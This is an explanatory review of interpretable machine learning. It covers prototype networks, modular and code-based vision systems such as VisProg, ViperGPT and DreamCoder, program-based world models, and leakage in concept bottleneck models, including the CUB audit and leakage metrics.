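ComFe's results on ImageNet show that a prototype system can handle 1,000 classes with little or no loss of accuracy. Mannix and colleagues call ComFe the first interpretable method they know of that works at this scale. Classification-by-Components had run on ImageNet in 2019, but with much lower accuracy. ComFe's gains over the weighted sum do not show that prototypes improve accuracy, because the weighted sum received only one summary of each photo, while ComFe used all the patches and had between 8 and 57 million additional weights to train.

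Without part labels, ComFe consistently divided birds into a head, a body, and wings with tail feathers. It often treated the head as background, because one background prototype matched the heads of many species, whereas ProtoPNet had given the woodpecker's head its highest score. Both systems identify birds well, so a sensible-looking choice of parts is weak evidence about which parts can identify a species.

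### Patches that look alike only to the network

A prototype explanation shows two image patches side by side so that people can see the resemblance. But the system measures similarity between lists of numbers, and patches with similar lists may not look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNet for this mismatch in two ways.

In one experiment, researchers altered 200 bird photos that the system had classified correctly, changing the pixels by at most 3 per cent of the brightness range, too little for people to notice. They wanted to make a prototype match the wrong place, for example a stored head matching a bird's stomach. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each photo and succeeded with at least one in 99.5 per cent of photos for one underlying network and 93 per cent for another. In the examples they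 show, the system still named the right species, so a user who checked only the answer would not have noticed the wrong match.

Someone has to design such changes deliberately, but the fault in the other experiment could easily occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photos of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the photos came from different sources, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. One version identified 80 per cent of test photos when they had the same compression as the training photos, but only 45 per cent of the uncompressed originals. The network had learned to use traces of compression to identify species, but its explanations still showed heads and wings and gave no sign of this.

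Training on deliberately altered photos cut the success of the first attack to 34 and 27 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Compressing randomly chosen training photos of every species made the similarities much steadier, though not completely reliable, and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points compared with an ordinary ProtoPNet. That remedy works only for faults that someone has already thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where people may not notice that a match is absurd.

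ProtoPNet meets Guide Labs' agreement condition, as any weighted sum does. People may still be unable to interpret its prototypes, because a picture of a wing doesn't show whether the network responds to the wing's colour, its stripes or the image's file format.

Some researchers have accepted the criticism. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues call it "misleading" to describe deep prototype networks as interpretable and accept at most "partially interpretable". They add that even the weighted sum can mislead. In PIP-Net, a later prototype design, the average weight was 14.1 for blue jays and 8.7 for green jays. At those weights, a similarity of 0.4 to a blue jay's part adds 5.6 to the blue jay's score, more than the 5.2 that a closer match of 0.6 to a green jay's part adds to the green jay's score.

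Others have tried to bring the similarity a network computes closer to the similarity people see. Mannix and colleagues cite Hoffmann's paper and rely on DINOv2's better features. Zhu and colleagues build prototypes by grouping the features of similar large networks. Such features may well match human judgement more often, but ComFe's accuracy figures do not measure that.

Direct measurements are still limited. *OPAL* (2026) uses two tests that are now common, consistency (how regularly a prototype lands on the same body part in different photos) and stability (whether it stays there when the photo changes slightly). Both require photos with labelled parts, which exist for only one of the paper's five datasets, the birds. A prototype could also land on the wing every time and still respond to compression in that area. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) compares prototypes with new photos using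 two formulas designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. Its matches scored 17 per cent better than ProtoPFormer's, but no people judged them. Even if people found the matches similar, the model could be using something they can't see, so the more informative test is to change one property, as in the JPEG experiment, and check whether the similarity changes.

### A flower recogniser made of separate detectors

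All the prototypes in these systems depend on one shared network. An engineer can delete a stored patch, but cannot improve how the network recognises wings without affecting everything else. In a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Segerie and Gédéon described a small experiment with fully separate detectors. They saw it as a step towards AI written mostly in plain code. They chose one ImageNet class of flower and defined it by a short hierarchy, in which a flower has a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and a flower head has petals and a disk.

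They had also asked the language model Claude to build such hierarchies by revising a first version after each training photo. The results were sensible, but the hierarchy kept growing with the number of photos. They used the simple version for the flower.

Next, they cut training photos into segments and sorted the segments by hand into petals, disks, leaves and stems. They had hoped to use Claude or LLaVA, another model that accepts images, for the sorting, but both were too unreliable. Each detector was a network with fewer than 1,000 weights, trained on single segments against a black background. Some still recognised their parts fairly well in whole photos.

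| Part | Input | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower head | Petal and disk detectors | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf | Photo | 960 | About 90% |
| Stem | Photo | 960 | About 90% |
| Whole flower | Flower head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76% |

Segerie and Gédéon then replaced the petal detector with another they had trained from a different random start on slightly different data. Accuracy did not noticeably drop, even though they did not retrain the rest. This would almost certainly fail in an ordinary network, because two training runs arrange their features differently and a layer from one network would send meaningless numbers to the next layer of the other. Here, both detectors had learned to output a petal score, which was all the flower-head network used from them.

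They could also inspect the system part by part. On one photo, the petal detector was right and the disk detector was wrong, so they knew to repair the disk detector.

The whole system classified 76 per cent of the test photos correctly. Half the photos showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. An ordinary three-layer network with about 1,000 weights scored 92 per cent. The system of parts made three times as many mistakes, although its detectors had more weights in total.

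Errors in the parts could account for much of this gap. If the flower-head, leaf and stem detectors made their mistakes independently, all three would be right on only 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 69 per cent of photos. The black backgrounds probably contributed too, since real photos contain grass and shadows that were missing from the detectors' training images. Some of the ordinary network's extra accuracy may also come from recognising gardens, because it was trained on whole photos and can use the surroundings as a clue. Separate parts are supposed to prevent this kind of shortcut. The experiment cannot distinguish these causes. Training the same detectors on parts in their natural surroundings would show how much of the gap comes from the black backgrounds.

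The successful swap is the most interesting result but the least precisely reported, because Segerie and Gédéon give neither the change in accuracy nor the number of test photos. If they used 200 photos, chance could move an accuracy of 85 per cent by about 5 points in either direction, which could hide a moderate loss. The two petal detectors were also closely related. A harder test would replace a detector that has a known fault, such as mistaking paper pinwheels for petals, and check that the system improves on pinwheels and gets no worse on anything else.

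One class of flower is enough to show that small, separately trained detectors can work together and that at least one of them can be replaced. But it is little evidence of how they would perform in a system with 1,000 classes, where one petal detector has to work for daisies, roses and tulips, and a replacement that improves recognition of one flower may worsen recognition of another. The hand sorting is probably less of an obstacle now than in 2024, since De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do similar labelling for their bottleneck models.

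## Parts written as code

Segerie and Gédéon's flower recogniser consisted of small networks, not code, and it could answer only one question, whether a photo shows a flower. A program built from reusable functions can answer many more. To check whether a photo shows more daisies than tulips, a program could run

count(find("daisy")) > count(find("tulip"))

If the computer prints the value of each step, a person can follow the run line by line. Suppose it prints 3 for daisies and 5 for tulips, but the photo has six daisies and five tulips. The counting and comparison are simple arithmetic, so the fault must be in finding the daisies. In some designs, only this outer program is code and networks still find the flowers, while in others the features are code as well.

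### Networks assembled for each question

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, joined small networks, called modules, into a different larger network for each question about an image. The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" needs five modules:

1. attend[red] marks the red areas of the image.
2. attend[circle] marks the circles.
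3. re-attend[above] shifts the marks on the circles upwards.
4. combine[and] keeps the places where the shifted marks overlap with the red areas.
5. measure[is] answers "yes" if any marks remain.

The marks are heatmaps, with one number for each position in the image. Standard grammar software works out the question's structure, and fixed rules turn it into an arrangement of modules. On a dataset of coloured shapes, eight modules formed 164 arrangements, and the system beat competing methods by up to 25 percentage points. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) later trained a network to choose the arrangement instead. On CLEVR, another dataset of multi-step questions about images, it made nearly 50 per cent fewer errors than the best earlier methods.

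Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' output with the prediction of another network that received only the question. This network helped with grammar, such as choosing between "kite" and "kites", and could guess that a bear is brown when the image was unclear. Its contribution is a residual, because it can change the answer without involving any module.

The module names also may not accurately describe what the modules do. Training adjusts all the modules together based only on the final answer, so it never directly rewards attend[red] for marking red things.

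### Whether modules do what their names say

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested this on NLVR2, a dataset where the task is to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photos. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds and counts the dogs, keeps only the black ones, counts again, and compares the two counts. In one example, a network correctly answered "false", but its find module had missed a dog, apparently because it was also doing some of the filtering.

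The researchers supplied correct programs, so that errors could come only from the modules. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. Each system received a score from 0 to 1, which was high only if its modules selected most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The systems could choose only among boxes proposed by an object detector, so the highest possible score was 0.89.

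| System | Accuracy | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a small learned counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words and extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular system had the least meaningful modules. Its counter received the objects' visual features as well as the find module's probabilities, so it could find objects itself. In one case it correctly counted three objects even though most of the find module's probabilities were meaningless. The two simpler counters had no access to the visual features, so training had to improve the modules that supplied their input.

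The way the underlying network represents words caused another problem. In the phrase "red car", the numbers that represent "car" can also encode "red". The module find[car] might then select only red cars, so filter[red] has no effect. For the last system in the table, Subramanian and colleagues hid the words that a module was not supposed to use. They also trained the find and filter modules beforehand on images with labelled objects.

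Even that system reached only about half of the possible score, and it scored much lower on rare objects than on common ones. The find module scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins. In Guide Labs' terms, these modules fail the interpretation condition. An engineer who reused find[dogs] in a new program to count all the dogs might count only the black ones.

More meaningful modules did not help the image systems with longer or unfamiliar programs, but they did help a similar system that answered questions about written passages. That system was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Extra training on what each module should output raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100.

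### Language models that write the program

Modules can't take over each other's functions during training if they are never trained together. In VisProg (Gupta and Kembhavi, *Visual Programming*, 2022) and ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, *ViperGPT*, 2023), a language model writes a program that calls existing vision models.

VisProg gives GPT-3 a few instructions, each paired with a handwritten program, followed by a new instruction. GPT-3 then writes a program for the new instruction without access to the image. To determine whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets, one program locates the people, crops the area to their left and checks it for a small truck. It returns "left" if it finds one and "right" otherwise. Anyone who reads these steps can predict that the program will answer "right" for a photo with no truck.

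VisProg also saves a picture or value for every step. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected these records for about 100 examples of each task. In GQA, a dataset of multi-step questions about images, the most common cause of error was a wrong program, which affected 16 per cent of the examples. People also used the records to reword their instructions, for example by replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance". In a task of finding and naming people and objects, such changes raised the score from 63.7 to 75.7 out of 100.

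ViperGPT's language model writes ordinary Python. To work out how many muffins each child in a photo can have if they share fairly, its program finds 8 muffins and 2 children and divides 8 by 2 to get 4. The program uses division that rounds down, so a reader can tell that 9 muffins would also give 4.

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the program, because the computer calculates the answer from the values it displays, but the tools it calls remain opaque. Another program finds a drink without alcohol by having a vision model name each drink and GPT-3 judge whether it contains alcohol. When the question is what one car maker's founder would say to another's, the program identifies the two founders and GPT-3 writes the entire reply.

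Neither system was trained for the tasks it was tested on. VisProg answered 50.5 per cent of GQA questions correctly, against 47.8 per cent for the question-answering network it used as a tool. On a different selection of GQA questions, ViperGPT scored 48.1 per cent, against 44.7 for its main tool and 72.1 for the best model trained on the task. It beat the best trained model on a set of hard questions about causes in videos, scoring 56.4 per cent against 47.8. But *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) found that ViperGPT's performance depends heavily on the human-written examples in its prompt.

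Both systems write a new program for every question, so testing one program gives little assurance about the next. *VisualCoding* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which a language model improves one program for a family of tasks by running it on labelled examples. The program then stays fixed, so engineers can test it before it is used, as they could test the flower rule.

### A library built by compression

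People choose the tools for VisProg and ViperGPT. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that also learns the functions from which it composes its programs. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks. A task might consist of several unsorted lists, each paired with the same list in order. The system then repeats three phases:

- **Wake:** it searches for a program that reproduces the examples in each task.
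- **Abstraction:** it looks for code that several solutions share and adds that code to its library as a new function.
- **Dreaming:** it trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need. The training uses tasks it has already solved and new ones made by running random programs.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder chooses the library *L* that maximises

P(*L*) × ∏ₓ max P(*x* | *ρ*) × P(*ρ* | *L*)

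Here *x* is a task, and ∏ₓ means multiplying the results for all tasks. For each task, *ρ* ranges over different ways of rewriting the solution already found, and "max" selects the best. For tasks given as inputs and outputs, P(*x* | *ρ*) is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 if it does not. The other two probabilities are higher for shorter libraries and shorter programs. Maximising the product therefore amounts to minimising

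length of the library + total length of the solutions written with it

Suppose one solution doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Each uses 10 symbols to step through the list and 3 to change a number, so together they take 26. DreamCoder can move the shared code into a function, which programmers call "map". The function takes 10 symbols and each solution then takes 4, one to call the function and 3 to change a number, so the total falls to 18. If only one task needed the code, adding the function would raise the total from 13 to 14, so it would not be worthwhile.

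DreamCoder discovered "map" from these two tasks. In a larger set of list problems, it learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th largest. Its program for sorting a list takes the largest number, then the second largest and so on, with five function calls. The same program needs 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

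DreamCoder also learned to edit text, for example by turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". Learning raised the share of 108 such problems that it solved within ten minutes from 3.7 to 79.6 per cent. Given numerical examples, it also found formulas for 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities.

DreamCoder's neural network only guides the search for a program. Once the program is found, it runs without the network, so both the features and the combiner are readable code. However, the tasks start from clean inputs such as lists, text and simple drawings, and none requires the system to recognise something like a petal in a photo.

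### Whether learned functions are reused

A shared library makes a system easier to check, because testing or repairing one function benefits every program that calls it. This works only if programs share functions. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two systems in which language models build libraries for mathematics. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas (small proved results) for use in longer proofs. TroVE collects Python functions for solving word problems.

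LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them were available as input for its successful proofs. The researchers checked the published records of those proofs and found one lemma that appeared word for word in two proofs, and none that appeared in more. A looser search for the lemmas' names found six that appeared in two proofs each.

In a further test, LEGO-Prover had a separate library for each problem, so it could not share anything between problems. On 12 problems, with two runs, this version solved only one fewer than the original. The sample is small, but the result suggests that LEGO-Prover gained mostly from repeated attempts and corrections.

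TroVE's records were not public, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again on 3,201 test questions. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, but correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. When they blocked reuse but kept the number of attempts the same, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two.

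In a follow-up study, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. No lemma appeared word for word in more than one of 273 successful proofs. LEGO-Prover often solved more problems than a simpler method with no library, but each attempt cost 6 to 14 times as much. With equal budgets, GPT-4o-mini solved 17.5 per cent of the problems with LEGO-Prover and 35.9 per cent with the simpler method. With GPT-4o, the two methods were about equal.

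The problems themselves may be part of the explanation. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions share little beyond what standard Python libraries already provide. How a system selects functions probably matters too. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas that might be useful later, whereas DreamCoder's objective favours code that several solutions already share. Versions of DreamCoder that stored whole solutions without compressing them solved fewer new tasks.

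### A world model made of small programs

A world model predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far and the action taken. An earlier system, WorldCoder, has a language model write one Python program for the whole environment. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead combines many short programs, called experts, each describing one regularity. In a video game, one expert might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another the rule that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2.

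Each expert provides a probability for every possible outcome. PoE-World multiplies them:

P(next | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ *p*ᵢ(next | history)^*θ*ᵢ

The history includes the actions, *p*ᵢ is the probability from expert *i*, and *θ*ᵢ is that expert's weight. The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a player beside a wall presses left, and the possible speeds are −2, 0 and 2. The expert on pressing left has weight 1 and assigns these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expert on walls has weight 2 and assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. After rescaling, the model gives an 88 per cent chance that the player stops and an 11 per cent chance of moving left. Away from the wall, the wall expert assigns all three speeds the same probability, so it has no effect and the chance of moving left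 is 80 per cent.

To build the model, the system has a language model write experts from short stretches of recorded play. An optimiser then sets the experts' weights to make the recorded events as probable as possible, and the system deletes experts with low weights. The system repeats this process as it plays and collects more data. An engineer can correct one expert without rewriting the others, although the weights might need adjusting.

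Piriyakulkij and colleagues paired the world model with a planner and tested it on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The neural baseline was PPO, which trains a network by trial and error. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and a score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means the player collected a key.

| System | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
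| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World had a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game and at most 3,000 steps of its own play. It lost at Pong, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only system to collect the key, although it succeeded in only five of nine planning attempts.

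PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and wrongly predicted that the player could fly around the map. On randomly chosen frames, PoE-World predicted the entire next state correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. Both systems received lists of objects with their positions and speeds, so they did not have to learn from pixels. The software that produced these lists was unreliable, and the researchers had to adapt it by hand for each game.

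### Recent programs against neural networks

Language models can also write the program that chooses each action. In *Code to Control* (2026), such programs outscored PPO on all six Atari games tested and ran faster than PPO's network. This is the strongest recent result against a neural baseline in games, but PPO was trained for only 100,000 steps. The Pong results above show how much PPO can improve with more training. The programs also received lists of objects instead of pixels.

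*AutoHarness* (2026) used the same idea for 16 single-player text games. Running the finished Python programs cost almost nothing, while the comparison runs with GPT-5.2 cost about 640 dollars. Writing a complete program for a two-player game was much harder.

Programs show their clearest advantage over neural networks on artificial tasks with an exact rule. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) used language models to find programs that fit labelled examples. On inputs of length 100, the programs were highly accurate at every task except one based on SHA, a cryptographic function. Two neural networks, each with more than a billion weights, scored between 49 and 59 per cent on all the tasks, where guessing gives about 50. A short program can check exactly whether a string is a palindrome, but no one knows a short program that recognises a flower in a photo.

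In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) tested their system, LeaPR, on less tidy data, including images of digits and clothing, chess positions and written text. A language model writes features as Python functions, and a decision tree combines them. Decision trees do poorly on raw inputs, and these features address that weakness. In chess, for example, a function can add up the value of each side's pieces. One version of LeaPR finds the branch of the tree with the most errors and has the language model write new features to separate the examples there.

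Poesia and Sampaio describe the results as "often competitive with neural networks". Readers can inspect every feature and branch, but one chess model used up to 50,000 lines of code.

Much smaller programs can be enough when the inputs already have meaning. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, which learns rules for tables and text. In each round, a language model receives up to 100 labelled examples, mostly ones that the existing rules handle badly, and writes one rule as a Python function. CLIPPER gives the rule a weight of about ½ ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the shares of the weighted examples that the rule matches correctly and incorrectly. If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.1, the weight is 0.55. CLIPPER makes a prediction by adding a constant to the total weight of the matching rules, without calling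 the language model.

The median set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER was wrong 22.5 per cent of the time on seven tables, against 23.4 per cent for a conventional rule learner given samples of the same size. The comparison was with other readable models, so it does not show how CLIPPER would do against a neural network. Its advantage seems to come from the language model's prior knowledge of the subject, because errors tended to increase when the researchers replaced meaningful column names and values with arbitrary codes.

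## When a feature carries more than its name says

A rule written by CLIPPER either matches an example or does not, so it adds only the result of its check to the decision. A neural detector's score, such as 0.87, can also hold information unrelated to its name, and a combiner can learn to use that information. This is called leakage, and the petal detector that also responded to lawns is an example.

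### Two species with red wings

Suppose a concept bottleneck has to tell apart two equally common bird species, A and B, which both have red wings. The concept "red wing" should be useless for this task, because its true value is 1 for every bird. But the detector gives 0.81 for every photo of species A and 0.87 for every photo of species B, perhaps because it also responds to the beak. The combiner can then compute

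score for species B = 100 × (red wing − 0.84)

The result is −3 for species A and 3 for species B, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.95. The model classifies every bird correctly. Its detector also looks faultless, because its outputs for both species are above 0.5 and count as "red wing".

The problem appears when somebody tries to use the concept. A birdwatcher looks at a photo of species A, correctly confirms that the wing is red, and sets the value to 1. The score rises to 16, and the model, which had identified the bird correctly, becomes practically certain that it belongs to species B.

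If *c* is the concept's true value, *ĉ* the detector's value and *y* the right answer, leakage means that

I(*ĉ*; *y* | *c*) > 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The formula gives how much the detector's value reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the concept's true value. In the example it is 1 bit, the most anyone can learn about a choice between two equally likely species.

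The result depends on how finely people record the concept. If species B has deeper red wings, the extra information is about wing colour, and many people would accept it as part of the reason. The formula still counts it as leakage because the label records only yes or no.

### The discovery of leakage

Two papers exposed the problem in 2021, a year after concept bottlenecks got their name. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt used post-hoc explanation methods to find which parts of an image influenced each concept in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. In their bird examples, the values for wing pattern and leg colour depended on the whole bird.

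Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, traced the problem to "soft" concept values, which can fall anywhere on a scale. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts that they also found leakage in sequential training. There, the task loss never reaches the detectors, so it doesn't reward them for encoding the species. But a network rarely gives two species exactly the same scores, and the combiner can use any incidental differences.

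### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* suggests measuring leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. For the two red-winged species, the true concept allows only a guess, so a model that is always right has a leakage of 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. However, a model can leak and still fall short of the best accuracy the true concepts allow, and this measure would then be zero.

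Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare the information in the detector's values with the information in the true ones. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

CTL = max(0, [I(*ĉ*; *y*) − I(*c*; *y*)] / H(*y*))

where H(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. For the red wings, I(*c*; *y*) is 0 and the other two quantities are 1 bit, so the score is 1, its maximum. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between two concepts:

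ICL = max(0, I(*ĉ*₁; *ĉ*₂) / √(H(*ĉ*₁)H(*ĉ*₂)) − I(*c*₁; *c*₂) / √(H(*c*₁)H(*c*₂)))

The score for a pair of concepts is above zero if, for example, the detector's values for "red wing" and "hooked beak" carry more information about each other than the real wings and beaks do. To score a whole model, Parisini and colleagues average each score over all concepts or pairs of concepts.

CTL does not quite match the definition of leakage. By the rules of mutual information,

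I(*ĉ*; *y*) − I(*c*; *y*) = I(*ĉ*; *y* | *c*) − I(*c*; *y* | *ĉ*)

The right-hand side is what the detector's value adds to the true concept minus what it loses, so a detector that encodes the species but often gets the wing colour wrong can score 0. A score can also be low because the model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports this for a design called ECBM, which had a CTL of 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck.

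Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on artificial images of solid shapes, giving the concept labels ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both models predicted nearly every concept and answer correctly. When they replaced all the concept values with the true ones, the model with more weight on the labels stayed accurate, but the other fell 67 percentage points below what its combiner could have achieved. The two leakage scores distinguished the models before any concept values were replaced.

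Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for the shapes. Parisini and colleagues call their measures "strongly predictive", which fits the upper end of the range, but for skin lesions CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. ICL's correlation with the loss was slightly weaker in most settings, and an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had almost no correlation with it for skin lesions.

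If an ordinary bottleneck's predictions get worse when people intervene to correct its concepts, it is leaking, but better predictions don't rule out leakage. Leakage can even make corrections more effective in models that use concept embeddings, because training can put more information about the answer into the vector for a concept's correct value than into the vector for its incorrect value.

### Four causes

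Parisini and colleagues identified four main causes of leakage. The simplest is too little weight on the concept labels during training. Raising the weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and raising it much further could harm task performance or increase leakage again.

Another cause of leakage is a format that can hold more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a probability can carry extra information in its decimals, and a raw score with no fixed range can carry even more. Models with raw scores leaked more than models with probabilities, even when training weighted the labels heavily.

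An incomplete list of concepts also makes leakage more likely. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may learn to encode clues about the spread in its value for tumour grade, so a doctor who corrected the grade would change those clues too. When the researchers removed concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

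The last cause is a combiner that is too simple for the task. The plain weighted sum, for example, mistook the orange on a tree for a flower. If training can also adjust the detectors, it can correct this by lowering the disk score whenever petals are missing. The answer improves, but "disk" now means "disk with petals". In tests with combiners that were too simple, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. Designers often choose a weighted sum because people can read it, but that choice can make the features match their names less accurately.

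### An audit of the bird benchmark

Many claims about concept bottlenecks are based on CUB, the dataset of bird photos that Koh and colleagues used. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the accuracy on this dataset comes from the concepts.

Most researchers give every photo of a species the same 112 labels, but CUB also has the original labels, in which one person recorded what they saw in each photo. The two sets agree on only about 82 per cent of photo-concept pairs, so a detector that reported exactly what the original annotators saw would be about 82 per cent accurate by the species labels. The standard models reach 95 per cent, which they can do only by predicting what is typical of the species, including features that the photo does not show.

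Next, the researchers trained classifiers to name the species from the original labels alone. The best was right 37.5 per cent of the time, while the standard models exceed 70 per cent. The 37.5 per cent is not a strict limit, because the annotators made mistakes and a photo shows shades that a yes-or-no label cannot record, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

Saralajew and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. The answer may bypass the concept scores, or the scores may depend on evidence that has little to do with their names.

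The test for a bypass was a new weighted sum, fitted to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. For a concept embedding model trained on the original labels, the sum was 52 per cent accurate, while the model itself was 68 per cent accurate. The other 16 points or so came from the model's vectors. For an ordinary bottleneck, the sum was 57 per cent accurate and the model 58 per cent. The ordinary model therefore made its decisions almost entirely from its concept scores, but those scores contained far more information about the species than the concepts should provide.

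### Where the extra information enters

Saralajew and colleagues name four design choices that could let information about the species into the scores.

The most important factor is the size of the area that each detector can use. In an ordinary image network, a detector for wing colour also receives information from the beak, the feet and the branch. The researchers compared such a network with BagNets, in which each feature depends on one small square of the image. A square of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2 per cent of each photo they used.

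They also compared separate final layers for each concept with a single shared one, and detectors trained only on concept labels with detectors trained on both concept and species labels. In every case, they measured how well a weighted sum of the final concept scores could predict the species.

| Area available to each detector | Other settings | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
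|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Separate layers, concept labels only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | The same | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | The same | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | The same | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Also trained on the species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared layer | 77.2% | 20.6% |

Restricting the detectors to 33-pixel squares lowered species accuracy by 29 points and concept accuracy by 5. Training on the species as well recovered 12 points of species accuracy but lowered concept accuracy by 20. In this test, sharing a layer made the scores worse in every respect without adding information about the species, so the evidence against shared layers is weaker than their place on the list suggests.

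The remaining design choice is the formula for the score. A standard detector's score is a weighted sum of activations. It depends on the direction of the activations, which should indicate the concept, and on their overall size. In one standard model, size accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores. When the researchers removed its influence, concept accuracy hardly changed, from 82.8 to 81.6 per cent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent. The model was identifying species almost entirely from size, which carried very little information about the concepts.

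With all four choices at their strictest settings, species could be predicted from the scores with 43 per cent accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues consider this close to the 37.5 per cent that the concepts themselves allow. The comparison is loose, because this model learned from the species labels, while the 37.5 per cent comes from the original labels. With the original labels, the strict model reached only 25 per cent. Changing to a BagNet may also alter more than the area each detector can use.

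### Looking at the head to judge the tail

Small squares also let researchers trace each score to the exact place in the photo that produced it. For the model trained on species labels, that place was close to the named part for 80 per cent of the head concepts, but only 18 per cent of the body concepts and 1 per cent of the tail concepts. The detectors for bodies, wings and tails were mostly using the head. A bird's head is the best clue to its species, and when every photo of a species has the same labels, a model that recognises the species can get every label right.

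Training on the original labels reduced this problem. The figure for body concepts rose to 46 per cent, although tails reached only 8 per cent.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part that each concept describes. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the average concept score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of why.

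The researchers did not test corrections by people, and the audit covers only one dataset.

### Training on meaningless concepts

A more direct test for leakage is to make the concepts meaningless and see whether the model still works. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this by shuffling the concept labels among the training photos, so a photo of a crow might get a gull's concept labels but keep its own species label. The concepts remain as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but they no longer reveal anything about the photo. The researchers retrain the model on these labels. If it then predicts the species in new photos better than chance, the concept values must be carrying information about the species that isn't in the concepts.

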